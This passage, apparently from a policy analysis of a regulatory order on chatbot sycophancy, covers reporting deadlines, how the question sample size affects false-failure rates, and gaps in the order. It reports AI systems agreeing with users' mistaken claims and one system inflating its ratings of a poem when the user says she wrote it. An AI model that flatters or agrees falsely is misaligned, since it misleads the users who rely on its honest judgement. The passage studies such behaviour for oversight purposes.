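5. The tester must send the full results to the regulator before each release. The company must publish a summary by 30 June 2027 and every six months for three years. The regulator may repeat the test through ordinary user accounts.

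The larger sample makes the tolerance fairer. If A and a new version both endorse 20% of mistaken claims, a comparison using 1,000 questions would wrongly fail the new version about one time in eight. With 4,000 questions, that falls to about one in 80. Writing and checking the questions would probably cost more than running them, but a regulator could spread the cost across several companies if it kept the questions secret.

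The revised order still allows A's level of false agreement. It also covers only questions with checkable answers, which makes it easier to defend under the First Amendment but still allows B to give every poem the highest praise. The regulator could require the company to publish how much B's ratings rise when a user says she wrote the poem, without limiting the increase.
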